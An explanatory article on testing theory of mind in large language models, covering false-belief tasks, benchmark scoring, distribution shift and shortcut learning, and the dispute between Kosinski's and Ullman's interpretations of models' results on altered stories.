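# Why no benchmark covers every scenario, and what tests of social reasoning in language models can show

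## Social reasoning, its tests, and distribution shift

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. Psychologists test it in children with short stories, and researchers now give similar ones to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In one story, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, finds it and reads the label, but she cannot see inside. The model has to say what she believes the bag contains.

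The answer is chocolate. To answer correctly, a reader has to distinguish what is in the bag from what Sam has reason to think is in it. The story comes from a study of language models by the psychologist Michal Kosinski. Ullman (2023) reprints it in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* before changing its details.

The term "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them makes it possible to predict what others will do. Psychologists still disagree about how people make these inferences. People may apply something like a theory, simulate the other person, or read visible cues more directly. But Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*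 that hardly anyone disputes that people make such inferences.

### The two false-belief tasks

In a false-belief task, a character believes something the reader knows is false, and the reader must say what the character thinks or will do. The popcorn story is an unexpected-contents task. In the usual version for children, described in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001), a child sees a crayon box, says that it will have crayons in it, and opens it to find candies. The experimenter then asks what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is there. Some experimenters instead ask what the child believed before opening the box. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) gives the example of a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, that turns out to hold a pencil. Younger children typically fail to acknowledge that they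 had expected anything other than a pencil.

In the unexpected-transfer task, someone moves an object while its owner is away. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced it in 1983 with a story about a boy, Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes off to play. His mother then moves the chocolate to a drawer. The task is to say where Maxi will look for it when he returns.

The best-known version is the Sally-Anne task, which Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith acted out with two dolls in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (1985). Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The correct answer is the basket. As controls, the experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning. A child who answers both of these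 correctly has followed the story and remembers it, so a wrong answer about Sally is harder to attribute to inattention.

Every child in that experiment answered the control questions correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers passed, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome, but only 4 of 20 autistic children. The 16 autistic children who failed all pointed to the marble's real location. When the experimenters repeated the scene and moved the marble to the experimenter's pocket, these children pointed to the pocket. They were therefore answering the question about Sally's belief with the marble's real location, rather than choosing the box out of habit.

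In their standard form, both tasks ask about a single belief. The order of belief is the number of nested mental states in a question. "Where does Sally think the marble is?" is first order, and "Where does Anne think that Sally thinks the marble is?" is second order. The answers can differ. Suppose Sally watches through the keyhole while Anne moves the marble, and Anne does not notice. Sally now correctly thinks that the marble is in the box, but Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket. Researchers sometimes count a question about where the marble actually is as order zero.

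### Why psychologists built these tests

Developmental psychologists wanted to know when children begin to understand that people act on what they believe. Ordinary predictions of behaviour cannot settle this because, as Bloom and German explain, they can be correct without any idea of the other person's mind. An onlooker who knows that there is chocolate in a basket, and sees somebody searching for food, may expect that person to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators on Premack and Woodruff's paper saw that a false belief removes this ambiguity. If the person believes the chocolate is somewhere else, only an onlooker who takes that belief into account will predict the search correctly.

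Three-year-olds usually fail the tasks by saying that Maxi will look in the drawer, where the chocolate is. Four- and five-year-olds often pass. Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies with 591 test conditions and found that preschoolers moved from below chance to above chance across various countries and many versions of the task. Many psychologists took this as evidence that children's understanding of other people really changes, although Bloom and German argued that the task also demands other abilities and that there is more to theory of mind than passing it.

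Researchers now give language models the Sally-Anne task, a test designed for preschool children, who have not read the literature on it. A language model has quite possibly absorbed a good deal of that literature, since developers train these models on vast amounts of text and Bloom and German wrote in 2000 that there were already hundreds of articles and chapters about the task.

### Benchmarks and how a language model is scored

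A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, which researchers use to score and compare models. A theory-of-mind benchmark typically contains hundreds or thousands of short stories, each with one or more questions.

The oldest way to score a model makes direct use of what a language model does, which is to assign a probability to each possible continuation of a text. The researcher feeds in the popcorn story, adds an unfinished sentence and compares the probabilities of the two candidate endings. In Kosinski's study, as Ullman reports the figures, GPT-3.5 (an OpenAI model) gave these values:

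| Unfinished sentence, in summary | "popcorn" | "chocolate" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sam opens the bag and sees that it is full of ... | 100% | 0% |
| She believes that the bag is full of ... | 0% | 99% |
| She is delighted to have found the bag; she loves eating ... | 14% | 82% |

Like the control questions given to children, the first row checks that the model's output tracks the real contents. The other two rows concern Sam's belief, the third indirectly, through what she is pleased about.

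Most newer benchmarks have the model write an answer, which a program or a person compares with the answer key. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than ten of them. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but the mark depends only on the option the model picked, so it is unclear whether the model understood the story. Open answers reveal more but are harder to mark. One benchmark, ToMChallenges, used GPT-4 as an automatic grader, and Chen and colleagues warn that its marks may depend on GPT-4's own theory of mind.

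A model's score also depends on how its answers are combined. ToMi, a widely used benchmark from 2019, asks several questions about each story, and its makers proposed counting a story as solved only if the model answers all of them correctly. This is much stricter than averaging over single questions. A model that guesses between two containers will get half of its answers right on average, but it will answer all six questions about a story correctly in only about one story in 64 (one half to the sixth power). Two reports on the same model can therefore give very different figures and both be correct.

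### Four kinds of distribution shift

A benchmark score measures how a model did on that benchmark's questions. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers trained or tested a model on and the cases it is later used on. Cases from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and those from a different source are out-of-distribution. The boundary is often unclear for language models, because few outsiders know exactly what text they were trained on.

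A program writes ToMi's Sally-Anne stories from templates, in simple and rather uniform sentences, so for a model that does well on them, new wording is the mildest change it could meet. For example, "Anne moved the marble to the box" might become "Sally was barely out of the door before Anne had whisked the marble away into her own box". The events and the answer are the same.

A test can also change what the story is about. The benchmark NegotiationToM replaces the story of a hidden marble with dialogues in which two parties bargain over several rounds. The questions are about what each side wants, what it intends, and what it believes about the other side. For example, a seller might falsely believe that the buyer has no other offer.

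Changing the question format can change the task even when the story stays the same. TOMBENCH has only multiple-choice questions, whereas FANToM, a benchmark of conversations, also has questions that require a list of all the characters who know a certain fact. A model can guess between two options, but to produce the list it must work out, without any options to choose from, what every character knows, including those nobody has mentioned for a while.

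The last kind of shift is to more deeply nested beliefs. BigToM stops at first-order questions, ToMi goes up to second order, and Hi-ToM goes up to fourth, as in "Where does Anne think Bob thinks Carol thinks Dave thinks the marble is?" Someone who has grasped the principle can in theory apply it at any depth, though people also lose track at some point.

Real benchmarks tend to mix these changes. A model tested on FANToM after ToMi has to handle conversation instead of narrative, everyday topics such as pets and personal growth instead of marbles, and unfamiliar questions, all at once. If its score drops, the score alone doesn't show which change caused it.

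### Shortcuts, and two ways to train a model

One reason a high score may not hold under a distribution shift is that the model has learned a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answer on a dataset without the reasoning that the dataset's makers meant to test. The standard illustration is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. He did so even for strangers, which made a trick by his owner unlikely. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or was out of his sight. Questioners who knew the answer unknowingly made small movements as the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped when he saw them. More sums under the usual conditions would not have revealed this, because the cue was there every time.

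Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, link Clever Hans to the suspicion that language models pass theory-of-mind tests by using memorised material and shallow rules. The character in a standard false-belief task is always wrong, so one such rule, as *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) notes, could be to assume that the character will make a mistake. In the Sally-Anne story, that means naming the container that does not hold the marble, which is the wrong answer if Sally watches the marble being moved. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, want researchers to examine other simple explanations, such as associative learning, as researchers of animal behaviour do.

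Whether a model picks up a shortcut depends partly on its training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on example questions paired with correct answers. An example might consist of the Sally-Anne story, the question of where Sally will look, and the answer "basket". The training program computes the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise it. Across all the examples, it tries to minimize the average of −log P(correct answer | story and question), which is zero when the model gives every correct answer a probability of 1 and grows without limit as those probabilities approach 0. This average depends only on the probabilities of the correct answers, so if "the container without the marble" is correct in every example, a model that follows this rule can do as well in training as one that keeps track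 of Sally's belief.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts, so it doesn't require worked answers to imitate. The model writes out an attempt, usually including its intermediate reasoning, and a rule checks the final answer, giving, for instance, a reward of 1 for "basket" and 0 for anything else. Training makes the rewarded attempts more probable and the others less so. Developers have used the method mainly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. It also suits a false-belief question with one correct location. It is harder to apply to whether a remark was tactless, because no simple rule can decide that. When the rule checks only the final answer, an attempt that reaches "basket" through muddled reasoning gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

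### The dispute

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared language models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 performed at or above human level on false-belief tests. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, passed the original popcorn story but still answered that Sam believed the bag held chocolate after Ullman made the bag transparent. Researchers disagree about what such results show, and in particular about whether any finite set of stories can show that a model has theory of mind.

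Kosinski holds that if psychologists accept these tests as valid for people, a model's success on them is evidence that it has the capacity they measure. Ullman replies that one clear failure on a simple variant should outweigh many successes, because a general ability would have carried over to the variant. Others attribute such failures to gaps in the training data, which developers can fill by generating more scenarios of greater variety. Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to an undefined term, since researchers have not settled whether a model must only match people's answers or must also reach them by the same kind of process.

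## The view that passing human tests is evidence of the capacity

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski posted a preprint, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, suggesting that language models had developed theory of mind as a by-product of being trained to predict text. He tested models on 40 false-belief tasks. Models published before 2020 solved almost none. The version of GPT-3 that OpenAI released in May 2020 solved about 40%, roughly as many as children of three and a half, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, which he compared with the performance of six-year-olds.

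Kosinski revised the tasks twice after critics and reviewers found weaknesses in them. A journal published the study as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), with a more cautious abstract that uses the phrase "ToM-like ability" (ToM is short for theory of mind). Developers have since replaced the models he tested several times, so his scores are out of date, but his argument would still apply to any model that passes.

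### Kosinski's forty tasks

A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021. OpenAI had collected the models' training data before September 2021, so the models could hardly have memorised these stories. Half the tasks are unexpected-contents tasks like the one about Sam and the popcorn, and the other half are unexpected-transfer tasks. In one of the transfer tasks, John leaves a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is at school. The model completes one sentence about where the cat is and another about where John will look for it.

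The most important addition in the revised study was a set of true-belief controls. These are stories that differ from the false-belief story in one detail, which leaves the character with a correct belief:

| What prevents the false belief | Sam and the popcorn | John and the cat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The character sees the truth | Sam looks into the bag before reading the label | John is still there when Mark moves the cat |
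| Someone tells the character | A cousin phones and says to ignore the label | Mark phones and says where the cat is |
| There is nothing to be wrong about | The label says "popcorn" | Mark puts the cat back in the basket |

Kosinski also reversed every story, for instance by swapping popcorn and chocolate. Each task therefore has eight stories with two sentences to complete in each, and he counted it as solved only if the model completed all 16 correctly. A model that picked at random between two words would solve a task about once in 65,000 tries.

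The rule also prevents a model from passing with some simple shortcuts. A model that always answers with what the label says will be right about Sam in the original story and in the control with the correct label, but wrong when she has looked inside or heard from her cousin. A model that always answers that the character is mistaken will fail all three controls.

Under this rule, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks (95% confidence interval 66% to 84%). It did better on the contents tasks (90%) than on the transfer tasks (60%). GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and the small models solved none. The January 2022 version of GPT-3, which had scored 70% in the first preprint, fell to 5%. The November 2022 version fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski corrected the stories, and to 20% when he added the true-belief controls. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%. So better controls removed most of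 the early evidence about older models, but not most of the evidence about GPT-4.

The comparison with six-year-olds is loose. Kosinski took the children's figure from the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues, and he notes that studies of children usually score less strictly. If anything, the stricter scoring makes GPT-4's result more impressive, but it also means nobody measured the children and the model in the same way.

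He also fed GPT-4 the stories one sentence at a time and sampled 1,000 completions at each step. After the first sentence, "Here is a bag filled with popcorn", GPT-4 almost always had Sam telling a friend that she had found popcorn. Its completions shifted towards chocolate once the story mentioned the label, and settled on chocolate when the story made clear that Sam does not look inside. In the cat story, when Mark moved the cat to the box, the completions about its location switched to the box, but those about where John would look stayed with the basket.

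Kosinski considers whether models recall the endings of similar stories. He argues that a model would still need something like theory of mind to adapt a remembered ending to the controls and reversed versions. Some exposure to such stories is also part of his claim, since he thinks the ability develops through training on text full of people with mistaken beliefs.

GPT-4 failed a quarter of the tasks, but Kosinski warns that failures have confounding causes just as successes do. He gives the example of underprivileged children who got an intelligence-test item wrong because they did not know what a regatta was. He also thinks that failing a few stories, such as the ones Ullman built from two of the 40 tasks, is weak evidence of how many others a model can solve.

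### The dilemma

Sarıtaş and colleagues relay Ullman's summary of a choice that Kosinski put to psychologists. Either the standard tests are valid and models that pass them have theory of mind, or the models do not have it and psychologists must re-examine the tests, and perhaps discard them, because they do not measure it. Both options are uncomfortable for anyone who trusts decades of research on children and doubts that a text predictor understands minds.

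Ullman accepts the tests as evidence of the capacity in people but still doubts that a model that passes them has it. Hu and colleagues use the mirror test to explain why this is consistent. An experimenter puts a red dot on a child's forehead, and if the child touches her forehead when she sees her reflection, she is thought to recognise herself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be a good one for children, because they do not work that way.

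The robot shows that the dilemma leaves out an option, but language models may not resemble the robot. Its engineer programmed in the one response needed to pass the test. Nobody is known to have written a rule for Sam and the popcorn into GPT-4, and a rule as simple as the robot's would not have produced the right answer in all the controls. A doubter has to suppose that training produced a more complicated rule that also falls short of theory of mind.

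Blaming the tests is also more plausible than the dilemma suggests. *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collects psychologists' criticisms of their own measures. The well-known Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, which uses photographs of eyes, appears to measure emotion recognition rather than theory of mind. One review of 220 measures for young children found that only about a fifth came with any information on validity or reliability, and that three quarters dealt only with beliefs. Someone who accepts these criticisms can reasonably reject Kosinski's conclusion, but must also give up some of the evidence about children.

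### A battery of five tests

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, James Strachan and colleagues tested more than the understanding of false beliefs. The main set of five tests used 250 people, about 50 per test, though most of the study's participants were in follow-up experiments. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats. Four of the five tests were publicly available, so the researchers wrote new items for those four with the same logic but different content.

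| Test | What the reader has to work out | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False belief | Where someone will look for a moved object | level with people | level | level |
| Irony | Whether a remark is ironic | above | below | below |
| Hinting | What someone is indirectly asking for | above | level | below |
| Strange stories | Why someone lies, jokes or pretends | above | level | below |
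| Faux pas | Whether someone gave offence without knowing it | below | below | above |

People and models both scored close to perfect on false beliefs, so that test could not rank them. GPT-4's advantage was clear on the strange stories but only just statistically significant on irony and hinting (p = 0.040 for both). GPT-4 did not do significantly worse on new items, which counts against the idea that it had memorised the published ones.

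The faux pas results are the most instructive because follow-up experiments changed how to interpret them. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes Jill will get new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 recognised that the remark would hurt Jill, but it tended to reply that the story did not specify what Lisa knew. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or did not know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time. Strachan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 could make the inference but did not commit to it, possibly because OpenAI had trained it to avoid unsupported claims.

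LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, had outscored people on this test. The researchers then wrote versions in which the speaker probably did know, and neutral versions that didn't suggest either answer. People and GPT-4 changed their answers to match. LLaMA2-70B answered the neutral versions much like those in which the speaker knew, and it reported an offensive remark in every story. Its near-perfect score seems to have come from a tendency to say that the speaker didn't know, which is the correct answer to every item in the original test. A high score on a human test can thus be very weak evidence of the capacity until someone tries items with a different answer, as Kosinski did with his true-belief controls.

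### Nested beliefs

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) examines beliefs about beliefs. The researchers wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters, and 20 true-or-false statements for each story. Half of the statements concern what characters think or feel, with up to five nested mental states, and half concern plain facts of similar length. The researchers left the stories out of the published paper so that future models would not train on them.

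More than 29,000 people in the United Kingdom each judged a single statement. Street and colleagues number the orders differently, since they count the reader's own thought as the first, so their "6th order" is fifth order in the usual numbering of nested states. The table uses the usual numbering and gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Order of belief | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | GPT-3.5 | People |
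| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 100 | 100 | 54 | 96 |
| Second | 95 | 95 | 52 | 93 |
| Third | 73 | 79 | 57 | 82 |
| Fourth | 82 | 77 | 59 | 98 |
| Fifth | 93 | 71 | 41 | 82 |
| All | 89 | 84 | 52 | 90 |

Overall, GPT-4's performance did not differ significantly from people's, while Flan-PaLM, a Google model, did slightly but significantly worse. GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing, and its answers, unlike GPT-4's, changed depending on whether the question offered "true" or "false" first.

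The abstract highlights that GPT-4 outscored adults at the highest order, 93% to 82%, but the difference is not statistically significant and rests on 14 statements, each presented in four ways. Getting one statement wrong in all four presentations lowers a model's score by seven percentage points, so the dip at third order may also be due more to a few statements than to depth. The only single order at which GPT-4 and people differed significantly was the fourth, where people did better.

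Street and colleagues counted people as having answered a statement correctly if most of them did. The majority's answers are usually more accurate than the average participant's, so GPT-4 came close to a fairly demanding standard.

Street and colleagues take the results as evidence that GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM's reasoning about mental states goes beyond superficial statistical patterns. They give three reasons: the stories were new, deeply nested beliefs are probably rare in written text, and small changes to the prompt did not hurt the models' performance. They do not claim that the models have theory of mind.

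### Scores since then

Kosinski, Strachan and Street all tested models from 2023 or earlier, and scores for the leading models of 2026 on the same items are hard to find. *Understanding Large Language Models*, an overview from July 2026, still discusses the question using results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. However, according to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025), the stronger commercial models have improved steadily and score at or sometimes above the human average on standardised tests. The survey leaves open whether the ability behind the scores generalises.

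*Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* cites an experiment in which six models averaged 81% on five tests of emotional intelligence. The human average was 56%, but that figure came from the studies that originally validated the tests, so the models and the people did not take the tests under the same conditions.

Models have found broader test batteries harder. On *ToMBench* (2024), which covers eight tasks and 31 specific abilities, the best model, a version of GPT-4, scored 75.3%, ten points below people. *ToMBench* argues that the criterion should be robust performance across all the tasks, and that doing better than people on particular ones is not enough. New scores on the standard false-belief stories would add little, since even LLaMA2-70B scored near the maximum in 2023. Those who deny that models have theory of mind mostly accept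 that models pass these stories, but dispute what follows from it.

### Equal treatment of people and machines

Psychologists conclude that a five-year-old understands false beliefs by telling her a few stories and listening to her answers, without inspecting the processes inside her. If a model answers the same kind of story correctly, under stricter scoring, anyone who accepts the evidence for the child but rejects it for the model needs to explain the difference. Finitely many stories can never prove a general capacity, but that is just as true of the child, so it can't justify treating them differently.

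Kosinski draws here on Alan Turing and Daniel Dennett, who held that observing behaviour is the only way to find out whether others think. Turing wrote in 1950 that instead of constantly arguing over whether others think, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, likewise argue that calling models "just next-token predictors" does not settle the question without further justification.

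One traditional objection is John Searle's Chinese Room. An English speaker sits in a room and follows written instructions for responding to Chinese messages. To people outside, he seems to understand Chinese, but he doesn't. Searle concludes that a computer following a program does not understand language either. Kosinski agrees that the man understands no Chinese but thinks he corresponds to a single neuron. He imagines replacing every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room whose operator reproduces exactly what that neuron did. He argues that the whole would still understand Chinese, even though no operator does. He then imagines starting with a single room and adding more until the replica is complete, passing the size of a language model along the way. Theory of mind must appear at some point in this process, he argues, but he leaves readers to decide whether current models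 have reached it.

If one accepts its premise about the replica, the thought experiment shows that a system made of simple parts can have theory of mind. It does not show where GPT-4 falls on the scale, so the case for theory of mind in GPT-4 still depends on its test results.

A better reply to the demand for equal treatment is that we know more about people than about models before the test begins. The psychologist already knows that the child has a human brain and is growing up much as other children do, and that nearly all children come to understand false beliefs. A few stories are enough because they only have to show whether this child understands false beliefs yet. With a model, the stories have to provide almost all the evidence. Street and colleagues acknowledge that models develop very differently from people and have faced no evolutionary pressure to model other minds. Ullman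 goes further and would begin with a strong presumption that a model lacks theory of mind.

The difference also affects what a test measures. Strachan and colleagues point out that people find false-belief stories hard because they have to set aside what they themselves know. A model may have no perspective of its own to set aside. If so, the story is not difficult for it in the same way, and passing is weaker evidence of the skill that children acquire.

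Defenders of the view answer both halves of this reply. On development, Kosinski notes that children also seem to acquire theory of mind partly through language and stories, and that people with very little exposure to language acquire it late. Even *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025), which attributes most of the models' early successes to test items in their training data, grants that some aspects of theory of mind can emerge from learning a language. On evolution, Kosinski thinks training supplies its own pressure. He argues in PsyPost's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025) that what people write depends on their reasoning, personality and emotions, so a model that has to predict their next word must model these too.

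The same ability can also arise in different ways. Kosinski compares theory of mind to wings, which insects, birds and mammals developed independently. Street and colleagues suggest that if a model's behaviour is functionally equivalent to a person's, researchers may have to accept it as evidence of a new kind of understanding.

These answers work against the claim that only a creature with a human brain and a human childhood could have theory of mind. They are weaker against the view that biology counts as evidence. A biologist needs less proof that an animal can fly if she knows it is a bird, even though wings can evolve more than once. On this view, asking for more evidence from machines is not a double standard, because psychologists already know more about children. Pang and colleagues ask for such evidence in their reply to Kosinski. They argue that a model might pass by reproducing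 patterns left by the people who write its training text and rate its answers, all of whom have theory of mind. New names and objects in a familiar plot would not rule this out, so they ask for tasks whose whole pattern is unlike anything in the published literature.

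## The view that one clear failure outweighs many successes

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, tried something simpler than wholly new stories in February 2023, the month in which Kosinski posted his preprint. He took one popcorn story and one cat story from the preprint and changed a few details, so that the character should no longer hold the false belief. Ullman then ran the altered stories on GPT-3.5 with Kosinski's own method. This was the best-scoring model in the preprint, so he expected weaker models to fail wherever it failed. (Kosinski's later paper lists the same model, from November 2022, as a version of GPT-3.)

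### Four changes to the popcorn story

Ullman's changes to the story of Sam and the mislabelled popcorn depend on things young children understand, such as what a person can see and whom she can trust. The table gives GPT-3.5's probabilities for "popcorn" and "chocolate" after each change.

| Change | Sam believes the bag is full of ... (popcorn / chocolate) | Sam loves eating ... (popcorn / chocolate) |
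| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original story) | 0% / 99% | 14% / 82% |
| The bag is transparent | 0% / 95% | 58% / 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 0% / 98% | 15% / 78% |
| A friend, whom Sam believes, has told her to ignore the label | 2% / 97% | 13% / 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 10% / 87% | 35% / 63% |

GPT-3.5's failure on the last change is the hardest to excuse. Sam has just put the popcorn in the bag, so she can hardly believe that it holds chocolate, yet the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 87%. Ullman also noticed in other versions that the label had a strong effect when Sam read it at the end of the story.

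When Sam cannot read, neither word is clearly right, because she has no way of knowing what is in the bag. GPT-3.5 mistakenly gives "chocolate" a probability close to 1, even though the label means nothing to her.

GPT-3.5 got one of the eight altered sentences right. With the transparent bag, it preferred "popcorn" for what Sam loves eating, although it also answered that she believed the bag held chocolate. Ullman had first reported the "popcorn" sentence as a failure too. He later corrected the paper and traced the error to an extra space before "Sam finds the bag" in his prompt. With that space, the model preferred "chocolate", 53% to 39%.

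A result that depends on a stray space is poor evidence that GPT-3.5 understood what Sam would enjoy or that it failed to reason about transparent bags. Other models of that year were also sensitive to presentation. In *HANS, are you clever?*, Ranaldi and Zanzotto (2023) moved the correct option to last place in SocialIQa, a multiple-choice benchmark about everyday social situations, and the scores of four open models fell by 5 to 19 percentage points. A stray space probably doesn't explain most of Ullman's other results, because they are too lopsided, but he tested each change on only one or two stories.

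### Four changes to the cat story

In the original cat story, John leaves the cat in a basket and Mark then moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 98%, both for where John thinks the cat is and for where he will look. After each of Ullman's changes, the expected answer is the box.

| Change | Thinks the cat is in the old place / new place | Will look in the old place / new place |
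| --- | --- | --- |
| Both containers are transparent | 94% / 0% | 90% / 2% |
| The cat is *on* the containers, not in them | 97% / 0% | 74% / 25% |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | 97% / 0% | 94% / 3% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% / 1% | 54% / 43% |

GPT-3.5 still failed when Ullman had John look carefully around the room in one version and had the cat's tail stick out of an opaque box in another.

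The question about Mark is the neatest of the four because it adds no new objects or physics. Mark put the cat in the box, so his belief should be at least as easy to work out as John's. A model that has learned from many Sally-Anne stories that people search where the object isn't would wrongly give the same answer for both men, as GPT-3.5 did.

Some of the wording is unclear. Ullman kept the original's closing sentence, which says that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away. After the phone call, a reader could think this means John is unsure whether Mark moved the cat. In the story about Mark, the sentence says that both men don't know what happened while they were away. This is true of Mark only for the time after he left, and it is odd to say about the person who moved the cat. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* reports that GPT models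 did as badly on such changes as Ullman had found, but that 757 human participants also failed half of them.

### A hundred small products and 213 × 261

Ullman expects critics to dismiss his cases as outliers, since a model that passes twenty tests and fails one would normally get a good grade. He answers with an example in which someone claims that a machine has learned to multiply, and others suspect that it has memorised a list of answers. The machine gets a hundred questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score is over 99%, but Ullman thinks the average hides the most informative result. A general method of multiplying would also have worked on the larger numbers.

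A machine that has memorised the hundred products from 1 × 1 to 10 × 10 and a machine that can do long multiplication will both answer those hundred questions correctly, so these successes don't help to tell them apart. Only the second machine can work out 213 × 261, by adding 213, 12,780 and 42,600 to get 55,593. If it gets one such problem in twenty wrong, and the memorising machine gets practically all of them wrong, a wrong answer is about twenty times as likely from the memorising machine. If the second machine got half of them wrong, a wrong answer would be only twice as likely from the memorising one.

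A single failure can outweigh many successes if a shortcut would also produce those successes and if a system with the general ability would rarely fail that item. GPT-3.5's successes on the standard stories largely meet the first condition, since a model could get them right by naming the label or the old location. The second condition holds better for some of Ullman's changes to the stories than for others, judging by how people did on them.

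The failure also refutes only a limited claim. A machine that fails on three-digit numbers might still multiply any pair of two-digit numbers correctly, including new ones. It would lack a fully general method, but it would have learned more than a list of answers. Similarly, Ullman's stories count heavily against the claim that GPT-3.5 had acquired a general theory of mind, but they are weaker evidence that it had learned nothing about beliefs beyond the plots of familiar stories. Ullman concludes that such models have not yet learned anything like theory of mind, which goes further than the multiplication example supports. His conclusion also draws on a presumption against theory of mind in models, which he defends by pointing out that people readily attribute minds to things that have none, even the wind or germs.

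The argument does not apply to claims about reliability in ordinary use. If a shop only needs to multiply quantities below ten, a machine that has memorised the multiplication table is reliable there, and its failure on 213 × 261 does not affect the shop. The average error rate is what matters to the shop, as long as the test questions resemble the ones that come up at work. Anyone who wants to know how often a chatbot will misjudge what a colleague knows should likewise average over realistic cases, giving rare ones little weight.

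False-belief stories are hardly typical of daily life either, so high scores on them don't show that a model is reliable there. People usually know what is in plain view, remember what they have just done and believe what a friend tells them. A model that attributes false beliefs to people in such cases could often go wrong in ordinary conversation. Ullman's changes may therefore matter for reliability too, though his eight stories can't establish how often such errors would occur.

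### Why Ullman did not publish a generator

Ullman expected critics to complain that he had offered a handful of examples instead of a systematic benchmark or a program that generates variations. He thought such a program was feasible, but he declined to provide one. He did name some principles for it, which were to vary what the characters can see, vary what trusted people tell them, and ask about everyone in the story.

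Ullman worries that developers could use a generator to produce large amounts of training data. With enough variations, nearly every new story might closely resemble one the model was trained on. The model would score higher, including on later examples from the same generator, but researchers would be no closer to knowing whether it reasons about beliefs. In the arithmetic example, this would be like extending the memorised table to every product of three-digit numbers, so that the machine answers 213 × 261 correctly without having learned to multiply. Ullman adds in a footnote that his own paper probably contributes to this problem, and apologises to future researchers.

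Holding back the generator leaves too few stories to estimate how often a model fails or to check whether the author happened to pick unusually bad cases. Ullman says he did not list every case he tried. In the reply that Sarıtaş and colleagues quote, Kosinski also complains about the small number of stories.

A secret test set partly solves this problem, because outsiders can measure failure rates while developers cannot train on the items. A team led by Natalie Shapira tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on samples of SocialIQa's public and secret questions and found no significant difference in performance between the two sets. The researchers considered this inconclusive, since the models could have been trained on similar material without having seen the test.

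### From eight stories to a dataset

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, the same team (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) turned Ullman's changes into a larger dataset called Adv-CSFB, short for "adversarial commonsense with false belief". It has 183 questions based on 40 stories, with 110 on unexpected contents and 73 on unexpected transfer. For each of Kosinski's false-belief stories, one researcher wrote up to four versions following Ullman's changes, and another checked them.

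They also added true-belief controls, which Kosinski's preprint had lacked, to the contents stories. For example, Mark might come in looking for wine and find a bottle of beer labelled "beer".

The researchers had each model choose between the answer options and set it to give its most probable answer every time. These are the percentages of belief questions that GPT-4 (the version of March 2023) and an older version of GPT-3 answered correctly on the transfer stories:

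| Type of story | Older GPT-3 (davinci-002) | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original false belief | lower than GPT-4 | 97.5 |
| Someone tells the character about the move | lower than GPT-4 | 83.3 |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 93.8 | 68.8 |
| The object is on the container, not in it | 71.4 | 0 |
| The containers are transparent | 66.7 | 0 |

On the contents stories, most of the models did well on the true-belief controls. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than older models when the character could not read the label or had written it herself.

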